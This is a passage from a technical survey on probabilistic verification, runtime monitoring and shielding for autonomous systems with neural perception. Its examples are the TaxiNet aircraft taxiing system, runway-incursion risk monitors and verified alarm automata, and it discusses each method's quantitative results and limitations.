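With TaxiNet's errors, the aircraft turns right at the first step with probability 0.266. In most of these cases, the network gets the position right (probability 0.842) but estimates that the aircraft points left (0.304), and the controller corrects an error that does not exist. The aircraft is now one strip to the right of the centre and points right. It ought to turn left, but with probability 0.199 it goes straight on and enters the outermost strip. With probability 0.172 it goes straight on again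 and leaves the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is

$$0.266\times 0.199\times 0.172 = 0.0091$$

Other ways of leaving the taxiway within three moves add very little, so the total probability is about 0.9%, nearly all of it from leaving on the right-hand side. The probability of breaking the heading limit in the same three moves is about 1.7%. This mostly happens when TaxiNet estimates "left" for an aircraft that points right, as it did in 211 of 1,972 pictures, and the controller turns the aircraft further right.

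The calculation has to stop after a fixed number of steps, because an aircraft that keeps making such errors will eventually leave the taxiway. The model checker PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

### Rejecting doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime monitor to the system and verified the two together. The monitor inspects the network's internal values while the network processes a picture. They had run TaxiNet on 5,554 other pictures and used a decision-tree program to find patterns of internal values that occurred only when an estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern matched 755 pictures, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

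When a picture matches one of the chosen patterns, the guard rejects it and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system stops and goes to a fail-safe state. Of the 11,108 pictures, 82.1% pass the guard. The last two rows of the table come from multiplying out the published models with and without the guard.

| | All pictures | Pictures that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 11,108 | 9,125 |
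| Average error in position | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average error in heading | 7.9° | 6.4° |
| Correct strip | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading range | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Breaks the heading limit within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The guard improves the estimates only slightly but halves the risk of leaving the taxiway, because leaving it takes several wrong moves in a row and the guard makes each one less likely. The three probabilities above fall to 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111, and their product is 0.0039.

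Some of the model's assumptions favor the guard. It treats rejections as independent, which puts the probability of ten in a row at 0.179¹⁰, about three in a hundred million. But pictures taken in quick succession show the same piece of taxiway in the same light, so after one rejection another is much more likely. The model also assumes that no time passes while the system takes new pictures, whereas a real aircraft keeps rolling. And it uses a pass rate of 82.1% for every position and heading, although 95% of the pictures with a left heading pass, compared with 79% of those with a straight heading.

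### How certain the probabilities are

Every entry in the error model is estimated from a limited number of pictures, and the data are thinnest near the edges, where errors are most dangerous. The straight heading has 7,035 pictures, so a 95% confidence interval around 0.675 runs from about 0.664 to 0.686. The leftmost strip has 398, of which TaxiNet placed 101 correctly, so the interval around 0.254 is wider, from about 0.21 to 0.30.

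Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn such uncertainty into a confidence interval for the failure probability. FACT keeps each uncertain probability as an unknown in the model, derives a formula for the failure probability, and finds the formula's smallest and largest values given the counts. They computed intervals for a horizon of three moves at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it, although the guarded model was estimated from fewer pictures. For longer horizons, FACT did not finish within two hours.

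To get even that far, they left out every error that had never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 pictures, but if the true probability of that error were 0.1%, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing none. In the one case small enough to compute with and without such errors, leaving them out made very little difference.

### The next picture resembles the last

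A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for biased sampling. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the pictures are independent samples from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and that those conditions do not change. They call relaxing this assumption challenging but important.

The Markov chain also assumes that the perception error at each step depends only on the aircraft's current strip and heading, not on earlier errors. On a real taxiway, a shadow or a patch of fresh tar that misleads the network in one picture will probably still be there in the next, and may mislead it again.

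On the path off the taxiway, the aircraft wrongly goes straight on at the second step and again at the third, and the model multiplies the two probabilities. If every aircraft that made this mistake once made it again, the probability of leaving the taxiway by this route would be 0.266 × 0.199 = 0.053, almost six times the model's figure. As with the fog at the lane, tests of single pictures would not reveal the difference.

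### Daylight and darkness

Lighting is one cause of errors that persist from one picture to the next. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet put 70% of all the pictures in the correct heading range, but its accuracy was 91% on the bright ones and only 54% on the dark ones.

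They also made new confusion matrices that treat position and heading as a pair. The table shows some of the counts for an aircraft that is on the centre line and pointing straight.

| Light | Correct | Pointing left | Pointing right | One strip to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 964 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Dark | 499 | 621 | 14 | 13 |

In the dark, TaxiNet more often estimates that a perfectly aligned aircraft points left than that it is aligned. Each such error makes the controller turn right.

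Watson and colleagues then computed the probability of failure over 40 steps, in two stretches of 20. In the first column, the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9, and in the second, it starts in the rightmost strip with probability at least 0.9. Each result is the worst case over all starting distributions that meet the condition, so even the first column allows for one trip in ten to begin in the worst possible place.

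| Light in the two stretches | Starts centred and straight | Starts far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| Pooled data | 0.307 | 0.399 |

The pooled model treats the light as changing at random from step to step. For an aircraft that starts centred, it gives a risk ten times too high for trips in daylight and little more than half the true figure for trips in the dark. Its estimate is close to the average over all trips, which is 0.33 when the bright-only and dark-only risks are weighted by the share of dark pictures (about 57%, as the accuracy figures imply). But an operator who decides each day whether to switch the system on needs separate figures for daylight and darkness.

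The numbers are far too high for a real aircraft, even in daylight. Watson and colleagues advise treating them with caution because the aircraft model is so coarse. The comparison between bright and dark conditions is more informative, since the coarseness affects both.

### A separate model for each kind of light

Their remedy is to build one perception error model per lighting condition and to verify a trip as a sequence of scenarios. A scenario is a condition together with a number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, PRISM computes a summary with two parts. The vector *b* gives the probability of failure from each starting state, and the matrix *A* gives the probability of ending in each of the other states. The failure probability of two scenarios in a row is then

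$$b_{12} = b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

The aircraft either fails in the first scenario, or survives it in some state and fails from there in the second. Computing the summaries for TaxiNet took about 80 seconds. After that, combining them into a new sequence takes almost no time.

Nobody knows in advance when a cloud will pass, so Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for sequences in any order. It requires a condition on the probabilities of the starting states, with two properties. From every start that meets the condition, each scenario fails with probability at most ε. And if the aircraft survives the scenario, its probabilities at the end meet the condition again. The failure probability of *k* scenarios, in whatever order, is then at most

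$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For bright scenarios alone, they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.01, so the probability of at least one failure in ten consecutive scenarios is at most 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, ε is 0.306, and the bound for just two scenarios is 52%. This bound can be below the 55% for two dark stretches because its condition rules out some of the starts that the table allows.

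The method can also yield limits on where a system may operate. Watson and colleagues applied it to a simulated model race car that steers by laser distance measurements. When it started centred, the car failed with probability 0.338 on a course of four left turns and 0.069 on one of four right turns. They suggest that letting the car loop clockwise might be acceptable, but that it needs more work before it runs anticlockwise.

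An expert still has to list the conditions and supply pictures for each. If nobody thinks of a wet taxiway that reflects the sun, the rule for arbitrary sequences does not cover it. The model also still treats errors within a scenario as independent from step to step, so a patch of tar remains a problem.

### Acting on a set of possible positions

Verification gives a probability of failure, but stopping the aircraft from making a particular bad turn requires a shield. The belief-support shields used in the grid worlds account for every possible position, which is often too cautious for a system that relies on a camera.

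Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, limited the set of positions to the plausible ones using conformal prediction, which turns a network's single estimate into a set of estimates that contains the truth with a chosen probability. The network gives each possible answer a score. Researchers run it on calibration pictures that were not used in training and record the score it gives the true answer in each. They then choose a cut-off that the true answer reaches often enough. With 825 calibration pictures and a target of 95%, for instance, the true answer must reach the cut-off in at least 785 of them. For a new picture, the method returns every answer that reaches the cut-off, which may mean one answer for a clear picture and several for a blurred one. This works even if the scores are poor estimates of probability, although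 poor scores lead to larger sets.

The shield starts with the actions that would be safe if the true state were visible. An action is safe if some choice of later actions keeps the probability of failing in the next five steps below a limit. The conformal shield then permits an action only if it meets this condition in every state in the set.

Sometimes no action is safe in every state the aircraft might be in. In the movement model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, an aircraft that points left at the left edge has to turn right at once, but an aircraft that already points right must not. If the set of possible states contains both, no action is safe in both. In practice, the aircraft could stop, take another picture or call an operator.

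The 95% applies only to new pictures that come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures. Scarbro and colleagues took theirs with a simulated robot at random places on a taxiway, but a robot under the shield's control visits different places. They therefore leave a safety guarantee for the shielded system to future work, and suggest collecting new calibration pictures with the shield switched on, recalibrating, and repeating. The 95% is also an average over all pictures, so if half of them are dark, the set could contain the truth in 99% of bright pictures and only 91% of dark ones.

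A shield that has access to the true state does have a proven guarantee. If the limit is 0.1 and the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, then the probability of failure within *n* steps is at most 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This bound reaches 96% at 30 steps, so it is of little use on longer trips.

In the simulation, raising the target from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but made the robot get stuck much more often. The robot completed more runs than one whose shield used the network's single best estimate when the target was 95%, but fewer when the target was higher.

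### An interval for every error probability

A conformal set uses only the current picture. Scarbro and Mangal instead update a belief about the aircraft's state after every picture, using TaxiNet's error probabilities for each true state. These probabilities have an advantage over calibration on random positions, because a different controller changes how often the aircraft points right but not how often TaxiNet misreads an aircraft that points right.

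To allow for limited data, they replace each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval. If an error occurred in *k* of *n* pictures, the lower end of the 95% interval is the error probability at which *k* or more errors would occur with probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the one at which *k* or fewer would. These intervals guarantee the stated confidence for any number of pictures, which some narrower intervals do not. A TaxiNet model with 16 states and 16 possible estimates has 256 such probabilities. To be 95% confident that all 256 intervals are correct, one can divide the permitted 5% equally among them, giving each a confidence of about 99.98%.

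The result is an interval POMDP, a POMDP whose observation probabilities are known only to within a range. (Researchers have also learned interval models for runtime monitors.) Each picture therefore leads to a set of possible beliefs instead of a single one. This set soon becomes too complicated to compute exactly, because its number of corners grows exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler set, the belief envelope, which has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. After each action and reading, their program solves one linear optimisation problem for each new bound. The program's simplifications can make the envelope too large but never too small.

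Their example has two states and an action that does not change the state. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor now gives a reading whose probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. If *b* is the old belief in state 1 and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two probabilities, the new belief is

$$b' = \frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1+(1-b)\,w_2}$$

This is smallest when *b* and *w*₁ are as low as possible and *w*₂ is as high as possible:

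$$\frac{0.4\times 0.7}{0.4\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.4}=\frac{7}{13}\approx 0.538$$

The opposite choices give the largest value:

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.2}=\frac{27}{31}\approx 0.871$$

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the shield requires each action to be safe with probability at least 0.6. The lower bound on the probability of state 1 is 0.538, so the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a single belief of 0.727 and allow it.

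### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee contains two probabilities, one about the data and one about the trip. Let β be the threshold that the shield applies to each action. Let γ be the minimum probability that the system remains in a chosen set of safe states after an action that is safe in its true state. If the system starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions, then

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps})\ \ge\ (\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\ \ge\ \lambda$$

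Here λ is the confidence that all the intervals contain the true probabilities. With probability at least λ, the collected pictures lead to a shield that keeps the system safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)*ᴴ*.

For TaxiNet, with β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In simulation, 66% of runs at this setting avoided failure. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a threshold of about 0.9995. A shield that strict would have to block an action for almost any remote possibility of failure, much as a support-based shield does.

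Scarbro and Mangal hope that the intervals also offer some protection if the error probabilities change after deployment, but the intervals cover only changes as small as the sampling error. With 11,108 pictures, the 95% interval for TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy runs from about 69% to 71%. The accuracy is 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark, both outside the interval, and more pictures with the same mix of lighting would narrow it further. A designer could use separate intervals for bright and dark, as Watson and colleagues do with their models, or widen the intervals to cover both, but with wider intervals the shield would block more actions.

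### The shields on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields on TaxiNet, with the real error counts, and on three other problems. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Obstacle and Refuel are versions of the grid worlds, and this version of Refuel hides whether the rover has crashed or run out of fuel. A controller trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions. When the shield blocked an action, the system picked a permitted one at random.

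They compared the belief envelope with the support-based shield and with two shields of their own that need less computation. One keeps a single belief calculated from the estimated error rates, and the other tracks 500 sample beliefs. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. Each figure comes from 200 runs with error probabilities drawn at random from the intervals, using the threshold that gave the fewest failures. A dash means the computation was too large.

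| Problem | States | Possible readings | Belief envelope | 500 sample beliefs | Single belief | Support-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | – | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
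| Refuel | 344 | 29 | – | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 84 / 16 | – |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the support-based shield prevented most failures by stopping almost every run, and no run finished. For TaxiNet, it had no winning belief support. On CartPole, a single reading nearly identifies the state, so the belief supports stayed small and all the shields did equally well. On Refuel, there were too many supports to compute.

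Both the envelope and the much simpler single belief let some runs finish where the support-based shield lets none. On TaxiNet, the envelope's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than the single belief's, but that is only about twice the statistical error of the difference, and the researchers had picked the best of nine thresholds for each shield. In a separate series of TaxiNet runs, they varied the width of the intervals and let an optimiser choose the most harmful error probabilities within them. At its best setting, the envelope failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the single belief failed in 29.5% and got stuck in only 0.5%. The envelope takes 83 milliseconds per decision, which is probably fast enough for a taxiing aircraft, but the single belief takes about 9 microseconds. Scarbro and Mangal call the single belief the strongest lightweight default.

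They also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using pictures from the simulated robot. With a target of 99.5%, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. With a target of 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single belief failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. The single belief finished safely most often, in 38% of runs.

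All of these failure rates are high, and Scarbro and Mangal think that much of the remaining failure on TaxiNet comes from the task itself. A single picture is often consistent with several positions that require different corrections. A shield can block an overconfident turn, but it cannot recover information that the camera and the network did not provide.

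## Landing with traffic on the runway: monitoring a risk that cannot be seen

An aircraft about to land cannot stop and take another picture, as a taxiing aircraft can when it is unsure of its position. Until shortly before touchdown, however, it can go around, which means breaking off the approach and climbing away. If it did this whenever something might be on the runway, it would rarely land at a busy airport. It therefore needs a continually updated estimate of the danger, which a runtime monitor can compute.

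Junges and colleagues, who defined trace risk, use such a landing as their main example. A maintenance vehicle waits beside the runway and may cross it. As the aircraft descends, its perception system repeatedly reports the vehicle's position as "right", "middle" or "left", where "middle" means on the runway. The reports become more reliable as the aircraft gets closer. The most dangerous state is when the aircraft has arrived and the vehicle is in the middle. The monitor has to work out the danger from the sequence of reports alone.

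### A driver whose behaviour nobody can predict

The first section defined trace risk for a system in which everything uncertain has a probability. Nobody knows the probability that a driver ignores an instruction to wait. Junges and colleagues leave such decisions open in the model, which makes it an MDP whose actions belong to the driver. Let δ be a complete rule for what the driver does in every situation. For each δ, the monitor can compute a belief after the trace τ, and the trace risk is the highest value over all rules:

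$$R(\tau)=\max_{\delta}\sum_{s} b_{\tau,\delta}(s)\,r(s)$$

Suppose the vehicle starts on the right. If the driver sets off, the vehicle is in the middle by the next report with probability ½. The perception system reports "middle" with probability ¾ if the vehicle is there and ⅓ if it is still on the right. Let the state risk be 1 if the vehicle is in the middle and 0 otherwise. After the report "middle", the risk is

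$$\frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac34}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac34+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13}=\frac{9}{13}\approx 0.69$$

If the driver waits and the vehicle stays where it is, the report was wrong and the risk is 0. The trace risk is the larger of the two values, 0.69. A modeller who guessed that the driver sets off half the time would get 0.43. If the aircraft goes around only when the risk is above 0.5, it would land based on that estimate.

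Taking the maximum can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a driver who is still on the right could turn back to the hangar before the report arrives, and the system never reports "middle" for a vehicle in the hangar. One possible rule for the driver is to set off, then turn back if the vehicle has not reached the runway. Only a vehicle on the runway could then have caused the report, so the trace risk is 1. The maximum can come from a behaviour that rules out every harmless explanation of the readings, even if no real driver behaves that way. A modeller should therefore leave open only the decisions that are unpredictable.

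### Filtering with sets, probabilities or both

Filtering means updating an estimate of the current state after each reading, so that the monitor does not have to store earlier readings. This is easy in a model without probabilities, because the monitor only has to keep the set of states that fit the readings so far, as a shield does with the belief support, and report the highest risk in the set. Filtering is also easy if everything has a probability, because the monitor only has to update a single belief.

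In a model with both open choices and probabilities, each way of settling the choices can lead to a different belief, so the monitor has to keep a set of beliefs. This set is infinite because drivers may also choose at random, but it has finitely many corners. The risk is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief, so it is always highest at one of the corners, and the monitor needs to store only those.

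There can still be too many corners to store. Junges and colleagues construct a model with 2*n* + 1 states in which the set has 2*ⁿ* corners. The model can represent a vehicle that is equally likely to be in any of *n* hangars, where the driver could have parked at the front or the back of each. A rule for the driver picks front or back for every hangar, and each of the 2*ⁿ* combinations gives a different belief. With 30 hangars, the model has 61 states and the monitor has to store about a billion beliefs.

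The monitor cannot safely discard beliefs that seem harmless now. Junges and colleagues prove that, in an extended version of this model, every belief matters for some continuation of the trace. If the monitor has dropped a belief and the readings that make it matter arrive, the reported risk is too low. Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't work either. In one of their examples, removing a state with probability ¼ makes the next reading look impossible, which leaves the monitor with no estimate.

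### Starting again whenever a reading does not match

Junges and colleagues avoid the blow-up by reanalysing the whole trace after each reading. They first convert the model so that every state has exactly one reading, then change it in three steps.

1. They make one copy of the states for each reading in the trace, so that a state also records the time. This is called unrolling.
2. From each state at the final time, they add a transition to an end state "danger" with probability *r*(*s*), and one to "no danger" with the remaining probability. (They first scale the risks to lie between 0 and 1.)
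3. Wherever a state's reading differs from the reading in the trace at that time, they send the run back to the start.

The third step has the same effect as simulating the landing repeatedly and discarding every run that does not match the readings. The probability of reaching "danger" in the changed model therefore equals the probability of danger in the original model given the trace, which is a conditional reachability probability. In the example with the driver who sets off, one attempt ends in "danger" with probability 0.375 and in "no danger" with probability 0.167, and otherwise starts again. The probability *p* of reaching "danger" therefore satisfies *p* = 0.375 + 0.458*p*, which gives 0.69 as before.

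The driver's decisions are now the actions of an ordinary MDP, and the trace risk is the maximum probability of reaching "danger". Linear programming computes this in polynomial time, comparing the options in each state separately instead of listing combinations of decisions. For the 30 hangars, that means 30 comparisons between front and back instead of a billion beliefs. However, the monitor has to store the whole trace, and the MDP grows with every reading.

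### Filtering and unrolling compared

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated traces of up to 500 readings and allowed one second of computing per reading. The table shows how many of 50 traces each method completed within that limit. In these versions of Evade, the danger is a collision with the other robot.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
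| Airport, two-state sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Airport, two-state sensor, finer positions | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Refuel, simple sensor | 45,073 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuel, two-state sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Evade, only the other robot's intended direction hidden | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Evade, other robot visible only nearby, small grid | 1,001 | 25 | 50 |
| Evade, other robot visible only nearby, larger grid | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

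Filtering depends more on how many states fit the readings than on how many states the model has. In the largest model, the monitor observes everything except the other robot's intended direction, so at most four states fit any trace. In the small grids, a robot that is out of sight could be in many places, so many states can fit a trace.

The two-state sensor switches at random between two conditions, like the foggy and clear weather at the lane. Adding it made filtering fail on every trace at the airport but did little harm in Refuel.

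The unrolling results in the table come from an exact solver. A faster, iterative solver completed all 50 traces for the airport with finer positions, but only 35 for the larger Evade grid. It has numerical trouble with unlikely traces because almost every attempt in the changed model restarts.

These experiments measure speed. They cannot show how accurate the risks would be at a real airport, because the same model generated the traces and computed the risks.

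### Learning the probabilities from simulation

The monitor still needs numbers for everything that is not left open, such as how often the perception system confuses "right" with "middle". *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, by Skurka, van der Maas, Junges and Torfah, describes how to learn them from simulated runs. The result is an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability instead of a single number. The method also encodes the sensor's error probabilities as transitions. It requires the states and possible transitions to be known in advance.

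Every interval starts out almost as wide as possible, for instance from 0.01 to 0.99. Suppose the simulation visits a state *N* times and moves from there to a particular next state *k* times. Each bound *I* then becomes

$$I_{\text{new}}=\frac{n\,I+k}{n+N}$$

where *n* is the weight of the old bound. With a weight of 10 and 18 moves in 90 visits, the new interval runs from 0.181 to 0.279. If new data contradict the old interval, the method uses a smaller weight, so the interval adjusts faster.

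For each trace, the monitor reports the highest risk that any HMM within the intervals would give. This overestimates the risk, partly because each trace can have a different worst case. Suppose the driver at the airport certainly sets off, and the probability of the report "middle" for a vehicle on the runway is between 0.65 and 0.85. After the report "middle", the risk is highest, at 0.72, if this probability is 0.85, because the report is stronger evidence of a vehicle when the sensor detects vehicles well. After any other report, the risk is highest, at 0.34, if the probability is 0.65, because the sensor is then more likely to have missed the vehicle. The monitor reports these two risks even though no single probability would give both. If the true probability is 0.75, the correct risks are 0.69 and 0.27.

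The paper proves that the monitor never underestimates the risk if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, and that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. Neither result establishes how likely the intervals are to contain the true probabilities at any given point. In the example above, 9,990 visits in a single batch would shrink the interval to a width of about 0.001, while the sampling error for a probability of 0.2 would still be about 0.004, so the interval would usually miss the true value. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for TaxiNet have a stated confidence, but these intervals do not, so the evidence that the monitor is cautious in practice has to come from experiments.

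The method also identifies where more data is needed. It samples traces and computes the lowest and highest risk for each. If the gap between them is too wide, it simulates more runs from states that could have produced that trace, and it stops when the average gap is small enough. This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which a real aircraft cannot do.

### How the learned monitors performed

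Skurka and colleagues compared their monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. Even the ideal monitor misses some accidents, because the readings do not determine the state. On all but the largest models, the interval monitor missed no more accidents than the ideal one at any alarm threshold, with one exception, and raised only slightly more false alarms. The exception was a version of the game snakes and ladders in which the researchers withheld some state variables from the learner. The guarantees do not cover this case, because the learned model lacks some of the true states.

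They also trained two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from data. One used simple regression and missed far more of the dangerous traces. The other combined a neural network with conformal prediction and was very inaccurate, which the researchers attribute to its being designed for systems without random behaviour. The interval monitor had an advantage in this comparison because its learner knew all the states and possible transitions beforehand, so the results reflect that knowledge as much as the use of intervals.

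The comparison with an ordinary learned HMM isolates the effect of the intervals better. On one Evade model, the HMM monitor underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, and the interval monitor for almost none. Most of the HMM monitor's errors were small, but in a model built to contain dangerous regions that simulations rarely reach, it estimated a low risk for some highly dangerous traces. The interval monitor had equally little data on these regions, but its intervals there were still wide, so it estimated a high risk. On another Evade model, the interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the HMM monitor.

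All the methods failed on the largest airport models. With 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and learning the full model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The researchers suspect that they stopped learning too early and that accidents were too rare in the simulated runs. The second problem would be worse at a real airport, where collisions are far rarer.

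### Missed and false alarms on an icy road

A monitor is itself a safety-critical program, so someone has to check that it raises the right alarms. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) studies monitors that are finite automata. Such a monitor moves between a few internal states as readings arrive and raises an alarm in some of those states. It does no calculations with probabilities, so it can run on very simple hardware.

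Their example is a car that starts on a dry road. From a dry stretch, it moves to an icy one with probability 9/10 and slides off the road with probability 1/10. From an icy stretch, it moves to a dry one with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and slides off with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays there. The sensor detects a dry road but reads "icy" both on ice and off the road.

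After the readings dry, icy, icy, there are three possible histories:

| Second state | Third state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | Ice | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| Ice | Off the road | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| Off the road | Off the road | 1/10 × 1 = 4/40 |

The car is off the road in the last two, so the trace risk is 13/22, or about 0.59. A dry reading proves that the car is on a dry road, so the risk depends only on the number of icy readings since the last dry one. It is 0.1 after one icy reading, 0.59 after two and 0.87 after three, and keeps rising. With an alarm threshold of 0.25, a correct monitor only has to raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row, which an automaton with three states can do.

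van der Maas and Junges call a trace unsafe if its risk is above an upper threshold and safe if it is below a lower one. A missed alarm is an unsafe trace on which the monitor stays silent, and a false alarm is a safe trace on which it raises an alarm. A monitor is correct if it has neither among all traces up to a fixed length, the horizon. If the two thresholds differ, the monitor may treat the traces in between either way.

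These definitions depend on the risk, not on what happened. If the threshold is 0.25, the absence of an alarm after one icy reading does not count as a missed alarm, even though the car has already left the road in one out of ten such cases.

### Why checking a monitor is hard

To show that a monitor is wrong, one misclassified trace is enough, and a computer can check it quickly by calculating its risk. Finding such a trace, or proving that none exists, can take much longer. van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete. This means that the problem is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no known algorithm does that quickly in every case. (The result measures the size of the problem by the actual number of readings in the horizon, not by the few digits it takes to write that number down.)

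The proof turns a formula into an HMM. For example, the formula "(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *y*) and (not *y* or *z*)" has three clauses. The HMM first picks one of these clauses at random, which stays hidden. It then produces a random reading, "true" or "false", for each of *x*, *y* and *z*. If the readings satisfy the hidden clause, the run ends in danger. The readings true, false, true satisfy the first and third clauses but not the second, so their risk is 2/3. The readings true, true, true satisfy all three clauses, so their risk is 1.

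A monitor that never raises an alarm, with a threshold between 2/3 and 1, is correct exactly when no choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for checking monitors would therefore also be a fast method for proving that formulas have no solution. Van der Maas and Junges use the same construction to show that even approximating the highest risk of any trace is hard.

### Finding a missed alarm by synthesis

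The number of traces grows exponentially with the horizon, so testing each one soon becomes impractical. Van der Maas and Junges instead turn the search for a missed alarm into a synthesis problem. They extend the method of restarting after a mismatch, previously applied to a known trace, by having a policy choose the trace.

1. They run the model and the monitor side by side, so that each state records both the condition of the car and the internal state of the monitor.
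2. They unroll this combined model up to the horizon. After the last reading, a state in which the monitor is silent leads to "danger" or "no danger" according to its risk. A state in which the alarm is on leads back to the start, because it cannot be a missed alarm.
3. They let the policy choose the next reading. If it chooses "icy", the run continues in the states that produce an icy reading, and the rest of the probability goes back to the start.
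4. They require the policy to make the same choice in all states that belong to the same step. Each policy then corresponds to exactly one trace. Without this rule, the policy could choose different readings depending on the hidden state.

If the monitor has not raised an alarm by the end of a policy's trace, the probability that the policy reaches "danger" equals the risk of that trace. Suppose a faulty monitor for the icy road raises an alarm only after three icy readings in a row. A policy that chooses "icy" twice after the initial dry reading reaches "danger" with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 in one attempt. It reaches "no danger" with probability 0.225 and starts again with probability 0.45. Over all attempts, it reaches "danger" with probability 0.325/0.55 = 13/22. This is above 0.25, so dry, icy, icy is a missed alarm. With the correct monitor, the same policy never reaches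 "danger", because the alarm is on after the second icy reading and every attempt goes back to the start.

The policy first chooses a trace length, so that shorter traces are also covered. For false alarms, van der Maas and Junges keep the states in which the alarm is on and search for a policy that reaches "no danger" with high probability. Searching for a low probability of "danger" would not work, because a policy could achieve it by restarting forever.

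The tool PAYNT then searches for a policy that exceeds the threshold. If it proves that none exists, the monitor has no missed alarms up to the horizon. Synthesis here looks for a counterexample in order to verify the monitor, whereas in the grid worlds it proposed controllers and used verification to check each one.

### How far the checks reach

The table shows how long it took to prove that some correct monitors had no missed or false alarms.

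| Model | States | Possible readings | Horizon | Monitor states | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 132 | 72 | 10 | 31 | 6 s | 6 s |
| Evade | 385 | 325 | 9 | 288 | 80 s | 79 s |
| Airport | 128 | 32 | 10 | 394 | 21 min | 8 min |
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 4 | 16 | 489 | 24 min | 81 min |

van der Maas and Junges report that the check on Refuel covered 10²² traces. This number is too high, because 72 possible readings allow only about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ different traces of up to ten readings. For the icy road with 25 readings, they list 10¹¹ traces, although two possible readings allow at most 67 million. The exponents may be natural logarithms. In that case, the Refuel check covered about *e*²², or 3.6 billion, which is still a large number for six seconds of computing.

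Verification time increases steeply with the horizon. For the icy road, which has only three states, the check for false alarms took less than a second with 10 readings and about 21 minutes with 25. At one reading per second, the longer check covers less than half a minute of driving, and the monitor has no guarantee after that. Van der Maas and Junges leave very long and unlimited traces to future work. They also assume the HMM is known and correct, so a verified monitor can still be wrong about the real road.

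### Learning a monitor that passes the check

The check can also help to build a monitor. Van der Maas and Junges do this with L*, the algorithm that CPLUS adapts to learn controllers from a planner. L* queries a program about whether particular traces should raise an alarm, and the program answers by computing their risk. Once L* has enough answers to construct a candidate automaton, the program tests it on a few sampled traces and then verifies it. L* uses any misclassified trace to correct the automaton.

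For comparison, they ran the same learner with up to 100,000 sampled traces in place of verification. The resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 cases. Sampling can easily overlook rare unsafe traces, and rare situations are where a monitor is most useful. Verification did not always slow learning down, because it finds counterexamples that sampling would take a long time to reach.

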